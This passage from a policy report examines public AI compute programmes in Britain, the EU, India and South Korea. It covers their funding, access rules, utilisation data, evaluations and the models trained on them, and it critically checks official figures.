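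The evidence on demand conflicts more sharply. The University of Bristol reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, but London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied. Both can be true, because a call is oversubscribed when applicants ask for more than the hours set aside for it, and officials may set aside only part of the machine. London Economics also studied AIRR's early months, before the Sovereign AI awards had their full effect, and warned that capacity was already starting to limit demand. Bristol is planning a successor to Isambard-AI, so it benefits from evidence of unmet demand. Utilisation figures would help settle the question, and the government could publish them because the portal already lets officials track usage.

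### What users have made

UK-LLM is among the best-known projects. Pontus Stenetorp of University College London leads the team, which trained a large language model on Isambard-AI and had been waiting to use the machine before it officially opened. The project supports Welsh, Scottish Gaelic, Cornish and other languages that large international developers often neglect, and includes specialised work on English case law. Supporting languages with few speakers offers little profit, so it is the kind of use for which the Mozilla Foundation wants public AI. UK-LLM's success depends on how well it handles those languages and whether schools, courts or public services adopt it. Neither can be judged from a description of the project.

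McIntosh-Smith argues that training a large language model from scratch wasn't possible in the UK before Isambard-AI. This claim is too strong for companies, which could rent cloud GPUs, but more convincing for academics, most of whom have no cloud budget.

Doubleword, one of the six start-ups, used its award to make models cheaper to run. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* reports that its early results on Isambard-AI included loading models 70 times faster and compressing the KV cache to a quarter of its size without losing information. The KV cache stores a model's calculations about the text it has already processed, and it can fill much of a GPU's memory during long tasks. Nvidia also reports running costs 90–95% below those of other leading providers. Nvidia supplied the chips and Doubleword sells the service, so both benefit from a favourable comparison.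 The public may also benefit directly from the work, because Bristol is preparing a service that will run AI models on Isambard-AI for a wide range of users, and it credits Doubleword with some of the research behind the service.

Other users include a Bristol team that trains models to spot illness in videos of a herd of 200 dairy cows, and the government's AI Security Institute, which has studied how attackers can corrupt a model's training data. As with NSF's examples from NAIRR, the operator picked these projects to mark an anniversary, so they are weak evidence about the other thousand or so.

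### What the government's evaluation found

The government published London Economics' evaluation in November 2026. The science department had hired the firm for about £265,000 to assess whether AIRR had met its policy aims, according to a contract notice on Stotles, a procurement website. The report is more independent than Bristol's anniversary figures because London Economics doesn't operate the machines, but the department that hired the firm was also responsible for the programme.

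The evaluation covers AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation. Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the years that government infrastructure usually takes. Bristol's timeline, which doesn't depend on users' opinions, supports that conclusion.

The findings on benefits are weaker because they rely on users' own judgements in a survey. The vast majority said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and effort of getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services, a category that could cover either a commercial product or a new piece of laboratory software. The survey also can't show what users would have done without AIRR.

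UKRI's lottery could provide the missing comparison. When officials draw lots among Gateway applications in the same tier and round, the winners and losers should be similar on average, apart from any priority for newcomers. UKRI already has the names of both groups, and following them would give much stronger evidence than another survey of successful applicants.

The central estimate in a companion report on Britain's AI compute investments is a projected return of £6 for every £1 of public money. London Economics appears to have produced this estimate under a second contract, worth about £214,000, to develop a way of quantifying the benefits of AI compute. That contract ran from December 2025 to March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), and ended less than nine months after Isambard-AI opened. Few products based on the machine could have earned much by then, so most of the £6 must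 rest on assumptions about future benefits and how many of them public compute will cause.

For comparison, London Economics also estimated a return of £8.30 per £1 for ARCHER2, the general-purpose national supercomputer, in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026). ARCHER2 had been running for about five years, so the firm had a much longer record to work from. The two studies cover different kinds of spending over different periods, so the higher figure doesn't show that ARCHER2 was the better investment.

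### An estimate of national demand that doesn't add up

The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to estimate how much AI compute the country needs. According to Salmon, Technopolis put current British demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and found that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand.

These figures can't all describe the same thing. Fifteen per cent of 33–40 billion hours is 5–6 billion, over 100 times the most that Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public machine, could supply in a year. The full 33–40 billion hours would keep about 4 million H100s running all year. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw around 3 gigawatts, but *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that all data centres in Great Britain have grid connections for only about 2 gigawatts. The power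 comparison is less decisive than the one with Isambard-AI, because British users can rent computers abroad and newer chips need less electricity for the same work.

Mistakenly writing "billion" for "million" wouldn't explain the problem either. If the whole country needed only 33–40 million hours, Isambard-AI alone could supply more than that, and start-ups would not have asked one fund for 67 million. The 15% may be a share of survey responses rather than computing hours. Until someone reconciles the figures, the total is a poor guide to how much public compute the UK should buy.

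The study's survey may still help show where people get their compute. Almost half of users relied on local or private clusters, and national facilities supplied just under a third of academic use. These figures probably overstate the role of public machines, because Technopolis and London Economics invited responses openly, and Technopolis acknowledged that current users of national facilities were likely to be overrepresented. The survey also accepted only one response from each organisation or research group, according to techUK's *High-performance computing for AI*, so a large company could count for no more than a small laboratory.

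## What have Europe's publicly owned supercomputers delivered?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a public body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers and share the time on them. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. France and Switzerland also have large national machines, Jean Zay and Alps. Researchers have trained several large language models from scratch on these computers, so Europe offers a more direct test than the United States or Britain of what public compute can produce.

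### How EuroHPC shares costs and machine time

EuroHPC has three kinds of member: the European Union, the participating states and private members. The Union holds half the votes on the Governing Board and the states share the other half, so the Union can block a decision but can't make one alone. The private members are industry associations, which contribute money and advise.

The current rules date from a 2021 regulation (EUR-Lex), which capped the Union's contribution at €3.1 billion and required the states to at least match it. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the Union's maximum to €4.1 billion.

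A computing centre in a member country hosts and runs each machine. The Governing Board chooses the host through an open competition, and the Union's share of the cost depends on the type of machine.

| | High-end | Mid-range | Industrial-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | EuroHPC | EuroHPC and the host country | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners |
| Union's maximum payment | 50% of purchase and running costs | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% of purchase costs |
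| Union's maximum share of machine time | 50% | 35% | 35% |

The EU's share of a machine's computing time is proportional to its share of the funding, and the host country gets the rest. Several countries can also host a machine together and agree how to divide their part, as the 11 countries behind LUMI in Finland do.

JUPITER's 24,000 chips, for example, could supply about 210 million GPU-hours in a year of constant running. EuroHPC can allocate up to 105 million of these to users across Europe, and Germany allocates the rest. Researchers in Germany can therefore apply for time from either half, while those in countries without a machine can apply only for time from EuroHPC's half. The regulation partly offsets this advantage by making a country that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine wait at least five years before it can compete for another.

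All of EuroHPC's operating supercomputers were in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, and JUPITER was fifth, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, appeared for the first time. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. The ranking is only a rough guide to AI performance because it uses high-precision arithmetic, which is important for scientific simulation but rarely necessary for AI training.

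A better measure is how long JUPITER would take to train a large model. If each of its chips ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed, the machine could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of Grok-3's training run, in about four months. No user is likely to get the whole machine for that long.

### AI factories and their users

In June 2024 the Council of the EU added "AI factories" to EuroHPC's work. The Council's *Boosting AI with supercomputers* describes an AI factory as a supercomputer suited to AI, combined with a data centre and a support service for users. The EU can pay up to half of the supercomputer's purchase and running costs. By April 2026 there were 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas", smaller centres that widen regional access, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026).

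Some of the 19 AI factories began with existing machines, so the total is not a count of new supercomputers. Others are still waiting for their main computer, including France's, which is to use Alice Recoque.

EuroHPC has separate routes for companies and academics. Under the terms it introduced in 2025, companies could choose between three sizes of award. "Playground" offered newcomers up to 5,000 GPU-hours, "Fast Lane" offered more experienced users up to 50,000, and "Large Scale" was for projects that needed more. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to keep about 23 GPUs busy for three months, and is two and a half times the maximum in Britain's Rapid Access route for small firms.

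The Union's share of machine time is free for public-sector users and for companies doing EU-funded research. Small and medium-sized firms can also use it free for their own innovation projects where EuroHPC considers this appropriate. EuroHPC normally allocates time by peer review, through calls that stay open all year, but its Governing Board can set different rules for projects it considers strategic. Other commercial users pay market prices, and EuroHPC can sell them no more than 20% of the Union's time. On a machine where the Union has half the hours, that limits commercial sales from its share to 10% of total capacity.

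Most users must take an "open science" approach to sharing what they learn, but small firms working on their own products are exempt. A start-up can therefore train a model on free public compute and keep both the model and the methods secret. The exemption makes the programme more attractive to start-ups, but the public then has to rely on indirect benefits such as jobs and tax revenue. Researchers don't have to release their trained models either, since they could meet the requirement by publishing a paper.

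EuroHPC can now accommodate military and security work more easily. The 2021 regulation directed it to focus on civilian applications, and the Council removed those words in January 2026. The original regulation already let the Union demand direct access for emergencies, security and defence.

### How much use, and who checks it

The Commission's headline count of factories and antennas shows capacity, some of which is still only planned. EuroHPC also publishes a list of projects that were awarded computing time. Like NAIRR's project counts, the list leaves out refused applications, unused hours and waiting times.

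EuroHPC's own examples don't fill that gap. EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026) presented two successful projects, in the life sciences and atmospheric physics. One came from Peter Ukkonen of Oxford University, who uses machine learning to represent processes in atmospheric models. The examples show that researchers outside the EU can benefit, but the organisers chose them to encourage applications.

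EuroHPC should already have most of the missing figures. Under the 2021 regulation, every host must set up a certified audit of its costs and users' machine time, and send the Governing Board an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. The Board must also monitor how the Union's machine time is divided between countries and types of user. EuroHPC could use these records to publish each machine's utilisation and the share of hours that goes to start-ups.

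In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, criticised the Commission for poor monitoring of EU-funded projects, weak coordination, and a lack of focused investment with a quantified goal, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. The criticism covered AI policy as a whole, so it doesn't show that EuroHPC was a particularly bad case.

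The rules have improved somewhat since then. Operators of the planned "gigafactories", which are much larger than AI factories, will have to report every year on how the Union's computing time is used. The Governing Board must correct any significant imbalance between types of user, whereas the 2021 rules only allowed it to. The reports go to the Board, though, so the public may learn no more than before.

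Evaluation has lagged behind spending. The European Commission proposed gigafactories in 2025 without evaluating the existing programme or carrying out an impact assessment, according to its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). It did consult governments, companies and public investors, but argued that the changes were too narrow to need an assessment. That is hard to accept for a plan that it later expected to attract €30 billion.

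### What researchers have trained on public machines

Public supercomputers have trained models that anyone can download, so we can judge their output without relying on user counts. The parameter and token counts below come from the models' developers. The FLOP figures use the same approximation as for the British awards, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
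|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Poro (2024) | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Minerva (2024) | Leonardo, Italy | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| ALIA (2025) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
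| TildeOpen (2025) | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Apertus (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

BLOOM was the first of these to attract worldwide attention. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, a project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. They trained the model on 384 A100 GPUs for about three and a half months, using roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours that the French state provided free. BLOOM covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone can download it, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

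A large comparison of language models by Stanford University in 2022 ranked BLOOM below OPT, a Meta model of about the same size, on English tasks. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the usual rule of thumb. By that rule, a model with 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens would have made better use of the same compute. The BigScience team could hardly have known this, because the research behind the rule appeared in March 2022, the month they started training. BLOOM did show that a scattered group of researchers could complete a training run of that size on a public machine.

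Apertus, an AI model released in September 2025, is the strongest case for public compute. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the national supercomputing centre. Training the largest version took about 6 million GPU-hours, six times the largest award that Sovereign AI offers British start-ups. The developers published the model, its code and the methods for reconstructing its training data, and allowed commercial use. They also excluded from the training data any websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even where older copies of the pages were available.

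The largest Apertus model averaged 67.5% on its developers' own set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8% for a similar Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba. Those competitors were already about a year old. Apertus did less well in mathematics and programming.

Compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle for Apertus. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released nine months earlier, took roughly half as much compute to train but scored about 20 percentage points higher on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and an experienced team, and it didn't accept the same limits on data. Apertus is further behind the best current open-weight models, which have improved considerably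 since DeepSeek-V3.

Apertus is still useful to people who care about transparency, data rights or less common languages. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to business customers, and a non-profit offers it to the public through a chatbot. Both make the model easier to try, but neither is evidence of how many people prefer it to the alternatives.

The models from EuroHPC machines are mostly smaller. Poro focuses on Finnish, Minerva on Italian, and EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages. They are partly meant to serve languages that larger developers neglect, so a general ranking would undervalue them. TildeOpen came from a competition in which EuroHPC and the Commission gave four companies 2 million GPU-hours each. Its developer, the Latvian company Tilde, focused on the languages of the Baltic region and Eastern Europe.

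ALIA is the largest EuroHPC-trained model in the table. Spain's government presented it as national infrastructure and announced two early applications that were still plans at launch: an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help doctors diagnose heart failure.

All these runs are small compared with what the newest public hardware can do. Running at 40% of peak speed, the whole of JUPITER could do the calculations for ALIA in about three days and those for Apertus in about eight. In practice, a team also needs many smaller experiments, a large store of data, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Still, if European governments gave one capable team several weeks on JUPITER, it could train a much larger public model than Europe's record so far suggests, though hundreds of other researchers would get less time on the machine.

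GPT-NL is a Dutch model whose developers prioritise lawful data over size. The research organisation TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute are developing it with SURF, a cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions that supplies the supercomputer. The government provided €13.5 million. The team trains only on text it has the right to use, and it has agreed to give Dutch news publishers a share of the revenue. This approach should appeal to public bodies worried about copyright. But GPT-NL is less open than Apertus, because the developers plan to charge professional users for licences. Its success will depend on whether public bodies choose it over cheaper and more capable models.

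### Gigafactories

The Commission wants much larger sites for the most advanced models. It said in its 2025 proposal that the best AI factories would have up to 25,000 advanced processors, enough only for "middle-range" models, and that a gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many. That is a reasonable estimate of the scale needed to compete with leading companies, which use compute for experiments and for running models as well as for training.

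A 2025 call for non-binding gigafactory proposals drew 76 responses, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Council changed EuroHPC's rules in January 2026 to allow gigafactories, and the European Commission planned to open the formal competition by the end of March. It opened on 30 July, and sites are meant to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

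The Commission had also raised the number of sites to seven in response to the early interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. It hoped for about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips matched an H100's speed and ran at 40% efficiency, a site of that size could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month.

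Most of the public money for the AI gigafactories is still uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and another €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an article by the European digital policy think tank Open Future. Participating states must at least match both amounts, which brings the total to €10 billion.

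Bidders have been slower to commit than the 76 responses suggested. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. On 22 October the Spanish business newspaper Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no offers had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. This was only mild evidence of weak interest, since groups preparing projects worth billions of euros have little reason to submit three weeks early. At the end of November the Commission extended the deadline again, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that this extension was for the second of the competition's two lots.

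Brussels has also tightened the competition's chip requirements while bidders prepare, pushing them towards more expensive Nvidia hardware, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The report appeared a week after the original deadline, so bidders who had planned to meet it would have had to rethink their design and its cost.

National funding is another difficulty. Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for the first phase of a joint site, and Spain another €50 million for the second, but they had not reached an agreement by 21 October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The Union contributes at most €500 million per site in one funding category and €1 billion in the other, so their €250 million would match only half of the smaller amount.

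At the start of December 2026, no gigafactory existed and the Commission had not chosen any winning bidders. It expects to do so in early 2027 and wants construction to begin that year.

### Who controls access when investors own the machine

Gigafactories would change who decides how public money is used. Under the January 2026 rules, the Union could either pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and own the corresponding part, or promise to buy machine time of the same value. The tender uses the second option.

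| | High-end EuroHPC supercomputer | Gigafactory under the 2026 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Union and the host country | Private and other investors pay for construction; the Union and states buy time |
| Who owns the machine | EuroHPC | The consortium that builds it |
| Who operates it | A computing centre that EuroHPC selects | An organisation that the consortium selects |
| Who decides its use | EuroHPC for the Union's share, the host country for the rest | Public authorities for the time they buy, the consortium for the rest |

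If the computing equipment cost €4 billion, the Union could buy up to €680 million of machine time, and the states would have to spend at least as much. If each side spent €680 million, the public contribution would equal 34% of the equipment's cost. That money could buy a smaller share of the machine time, because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff and buildings. The consortium would decide who used most of the capacity.

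This arrangement protects taxpayers from some risks, because investors pay for construction first and public authorities buy computing time only once the machine works. AI chips also lose value quickly, so owning them for longer is not always an advantage. But when the contract ends, public authorities have no machine to keep using and must buy more time at whatever price the operator then charges.

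The public's own share works much like EuroHPC's existing system. Access is free for public bodies, EU-funded research, and innovation by small firms and growing start-ups. The Union can also hold an open competition to award free computing time to European projects that develop advanced open models. The winners must make those models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses, which is a stricter condition than the general duty to practise open science. Such a competition could give a successor to Apertus far more compute.

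Open Future points out that the tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to rent capacity from the consortium's share as "anchor customers", whose long contracts help make a site profitable. They may run their own services there, and some of the site's sovereignty conditions may not apply to those services. A public programme that aims to reduce Europe's dependence on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could therefore help build data centres for them.

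The tender tries to limit that risk. A bidder that relies on a few large customers must present a plan, with dates, for finding more users in Europe. The consortium's lead company must also be headquartered in the EU and under European control, although Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that firms from the United States, Britain, Japan and India can join as partners. Whether these safeguards work will depend on European demand. If start-ups and public bodies don't need compute on this scale, the operator will have a strong financial reason to keep its largest foreign customers.

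Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. Each state's vote depends on how much money it has committed. The consortium needs this body's approval to move critical assets out of the Union, significantly change the site's ownership or purpose, or sign an access agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten the Union's interests. The consortium still chooses its ordinary customers and sets their prices.

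## What have subsidised GPU programmes in India, South Korea and Canada delivered?

India, South Korea and Canada pay for AI compute that private companies own or run. The EU plans a similar arrangement for its gigafactories. Since March 2025, India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has offered subsidised GPU-hours to start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

### How the subsidy reaches a user

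IndiaAI, the agency that runs the Mission for India's electronics ministry (MeitY), buys few chips itself. A subsidised GPU-hour normally reaches a user in four steps:

1. Cloud companies bid a price per hour for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the rate, and other companies can become approved suppliers by matching or undercutting it, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).
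2. The approved companies buy, install and run the chips at their own expense.
3. A user applies for hours through IndiaAI's online portal.
4. If IndiaAI approves the request, the state covers 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest.

The lowest bid for an H100 in May 2025 was Rs 153 per hour, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles official documents on the Mission. The state pays 40% of that, or Rs 61, and the user pays the remaining Rs 92. This matches the price the government gave in July 2025, as reported in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). At about 80 rupees to the dollar, the user pays roughly $1.15 per hour, about half the March 2026 contract price of $2.35.

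Officials usually advertise an even lower price of Rs 65 an hour, but this is an average across many types of chip. Veda.ng found that Rs 65 buys time only on entry-level chips. The ministry told India's Parliament that global rates were above Rs 200 an hour but did not name a chip, so the comparison probably exaggerates the saving.

A subsidy doesn't always make compute cheaper for the user. Suppose chips are scarce and users are paying Rs 92 per hour. If the state starts covering 40% of any bill, providers can raise the price to Rs 153. Users still pay Rs 92, and the providers keep the whole subsidy. India's fixed rates prevent this, which is an advantage over vouchers that users can spend at market prices. But when the market price is much higher than the fixed rate, providers would rather sell to someone else. And when demand is weak, they have idle chips, because a place on the approved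 list didn't originally guarantee sales.

### Money budgeted and money spent

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved Rs 103.7 billion ($1.3 billion) for the Mission over five years. About Rs 45.7 billion of this was for compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the parliamentary committee that oversees MeitY, published the Mission's accounts in *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

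| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Rs 5.5 billion | Rs 1.7 billion | Rs 0.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | Rs 20 billion | Rs 8 billion | Rs 2.6 billion by the end of December |
| 2026–27 | Rs 10 billion | – | – |

Nearly two years after its approval, the Mission had spent less than 3% of its five-year budget. The ministry told the committee that it had used the first phase to set up institutions and write rules. Spending was probably also slow because the state pays for GPU hours as people use them, whereas the buyer of a supercomputer pays for most of it at the start.

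The committee criticised the low spending and raised concerns about hardware costs, supply delays and data centres' use of power and water. Its members also asked why the ministry was late in procuring the 10,000 GPUs it had promised, when the ministry was reporting more than 38,000. The committee asked for wider consultation but didn't assess what users had achieved with their GPU hours.

### Chips offered, installed and used

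The 38,000 figure counts GPUs that companies have agreed to supply. In February 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs and already installed 14,461. A second round of bids raised the total offered to 34,333 by the end of May, according to NeGD (2025), a division of the ministry. But Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* put the number installed in mid-2025 at only about 17,300.

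Use was lower still. According to a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, reported by The Economic Times and reproduced by veda.ng, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users (38%) and users were running 7,418 (22%). telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users had taken up only a fifth. A month earlier, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) had counted 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, which is also 38%, so the think tank was probably counting assigned chips.

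Telecomlive blames slow installation, slow approvals and users' lack of money. Even at Rs 92 per GPU-hour, a start-up would pay about Rs 52 million to run 64 H100s for a year. People in the industry interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) described more practical problems. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said leases last at most seven days, which makes long jobs risky to start. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the available chips are better at running models than at training large ones.

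These problems help explain two seemingly conflicting reports from October 2026. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted an unnamed official complaining that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI developers were struggling to get chips. Both can be true if the idle chips are the wrong type, or if developers can't get them for long enough.

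India's government plans to encourage approved providers to sell their GPU capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates. This should keep the providers in business, but it means India can't count all 38,000 GPUs as reserved for its own users.

The second change moves much of the risk from the providers to the state. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. An official gave example prices of Rs 57 per hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and Rs 168 for an AMD MI300X. At those prices, running 10,000 chips continuously for five years would cost between Rs 25 billion and Rs 74 billion. The upper figure is more than the Mission's entire compute budget. Long contracts should bring the price down, and users will pay part of it, but the state will lose money on any hours that nobody wants. It will also still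 be paying for these chips when much better ones are available.

The Indian ministry also plans a government-controlled cluster of 3,000 GPUs, mainly for sensitive and state government work. By August 2026 it had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If that is a 16-bit figure, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

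### Who received the hours

IndiaAI automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours a month and sends larger ones to a monitoring committee, according to Takshashila. Start-ups need government recognition and experience in AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least five (five papers with at least five citations each) or a similar record. This rules out many doctoral students, who are among the people least able to pay for compute.

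The programme has few users for its size. In early 2026 the ministry reported just over 270 registered users. Ommcom News (2026) reported 190 approved projects in March, and ANI reported 237 in August, citing a minister's reply to parliament. NAIRR had supported more than 800 projects by September with far fewer chips, though many of its awards were probably much smaller.

Critics say that a few companies building large models have taken most of the compute. The official total can't settle this, because it conflicts with the reported size of a single award. The minister said the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, which is about ten days' use of 38,231 GPUs. But the largest early award gave Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s, and Veda.ng reports that the award was for six months. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official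 total for all 237 projects.

IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the total subsidy allocated at Rs 13.3 billion in May 2026. Even at Rs 323 per hour, the lowest bid for Nvidia's newer B200, the minister's total of 9.3 million hours would cost only Rs 3 billion. This also implies that the minister's total leaves out most of the large awards.

Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that over 85% of the compute subsidy, which totalled more than Rs 11 billion, had gone to developers of Indian generative models. It describes the money as "disbursed", but IndiaAI had received only Rs 4 billion for all its activities by February 2026, so most of the Rs 11 billion must have been promised rather than paid.

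A share of the subsidy isn't the same as a share of the hours, because the state can cover all of a model developer's compute but only 40% of other users'. Suppose everyone uses chips at the same hourly price. Out of every Rs 100 of subsidy, Rs 85 pays for Rs 85 of compute for model developers. The other Rs 15 supports Rs 37.50 of compute for everyone else. The developers' share of hours is then:

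85 ÷ (85 + 37.5) = 69%

If the recorded subsidy also covers only 40% of the developers' bills, their share is the full 85%. The charge is therefore correct for the compute IndiaAI had awarded by early 2026, but nobody has published enough data to check the hours developers actually used.

Whether this is a fault depends on the programme's aim. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few strong teams, because large models need scale. If the Mission had divided Sarvam's GPU-hours equally among 237 projects, each would have had about 76,000, enough for serious research but too few to train a model of Sarvam's size. Subbarao would guarantee a basic amount of computing time to researchers in areas such as Indian languages and safety, and give start-ups more as they show results. His approach better fits a programme whose stated purpose is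 to "democratise" access.

### What the model developers built, and what they owe

The Mission had chosen 12 teams by early 2026 and had approved 20 proposals by August. The largest award went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It received Rs 9.9 billion of the Rs 15 billion in one funding round (Agarwal 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*).

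Sarvam has released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, BharatGen has released multilingual models, Gnani.AI a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator. Sarvam's award was 18 times the maximum that Britain's Sovereign AI fund offers a start-up. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, running for six months at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times what training Apertus took. Sarvam probably used much less for its final training runs, but the award shows that a subsidy scheme can give one team more compute than any published model has yet received from Europe's public machines.

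The minister's list of launches doesn't show how good the models are or how many people use them. In November 2026 Sarvam announced Token Factory, a service that lets businesses pay to use its own 105-billion-parameter model alongside open-weight models from Google and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). The share of customers who pick Sarvam's model over the Chinese ones would be a good measure of what the subsidy achieved.

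The service caused a political argument because the government had supported Sarvam to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied Sarvam had misused its support, and that the company said the service runs on GPUs bought with private investment. If that is correct, Sarvam has done nothing improper. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* that the company's choice reflects the government's approach of picking champions without building the wider industry they need.

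Model developers keep the intellectual property in their work, and ordinary users of the portal don't have to share their models or data. The state's main return from model developers is financial. The ministry told parliament that it treats 40% of a developer's compute costs as a grant and will take equity for the other 60%. Veda.ng reports a total bill of Rs 2.47 billion for Sarvam, so the equity share would be about Rs 1.5 billion, or $18 million. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that investors valued the company at $1.5 billion, so a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million. That range is consistent with the $18 million estimate, but a stake that small will give the public little say over what Sarvam does.

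Takshashila proposes instead giving users vouchers to spend on any private cloud that meets open standards, and requiring them to publish the models and datasets they produce. This would speed up access and let other people use the results. But the publication rule might put off companies that need to keep their models private, and without India's fixed rates the vouchers could push up prices.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government shouldn't subsidise compute, because it gets cheaper without help, while good data in Indian languages will stay scarce. He and Subbarao are right that data is easy to neglect. But the price of a given chip doesn't always fall. The contract price of an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so a start-up that waited for cheaper compute would have paid more.

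### South Korea: failed tenders, then a state purchase

South Korea initially wanted more control than India did, and no company would accept its terms. The science ministry planned a National AI Computing Centre as a joint venture that would be 51% publicly owned. Private partners would have had to buy out the public stake on request and install a growing share of Korean-made AI chips. Tenders in May and June 2025 attracted no bids.

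The government relaunched the competition that September, cutting the public stake to below 30% and dropping the buyout and Korean chip requirements. In October, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT company, submitted the only bid. It planned to install 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and set a target of 50,000 by 2030. The state attracted the bid by giving up majority control, and with no competing offers it had little power to bargain over price or access.

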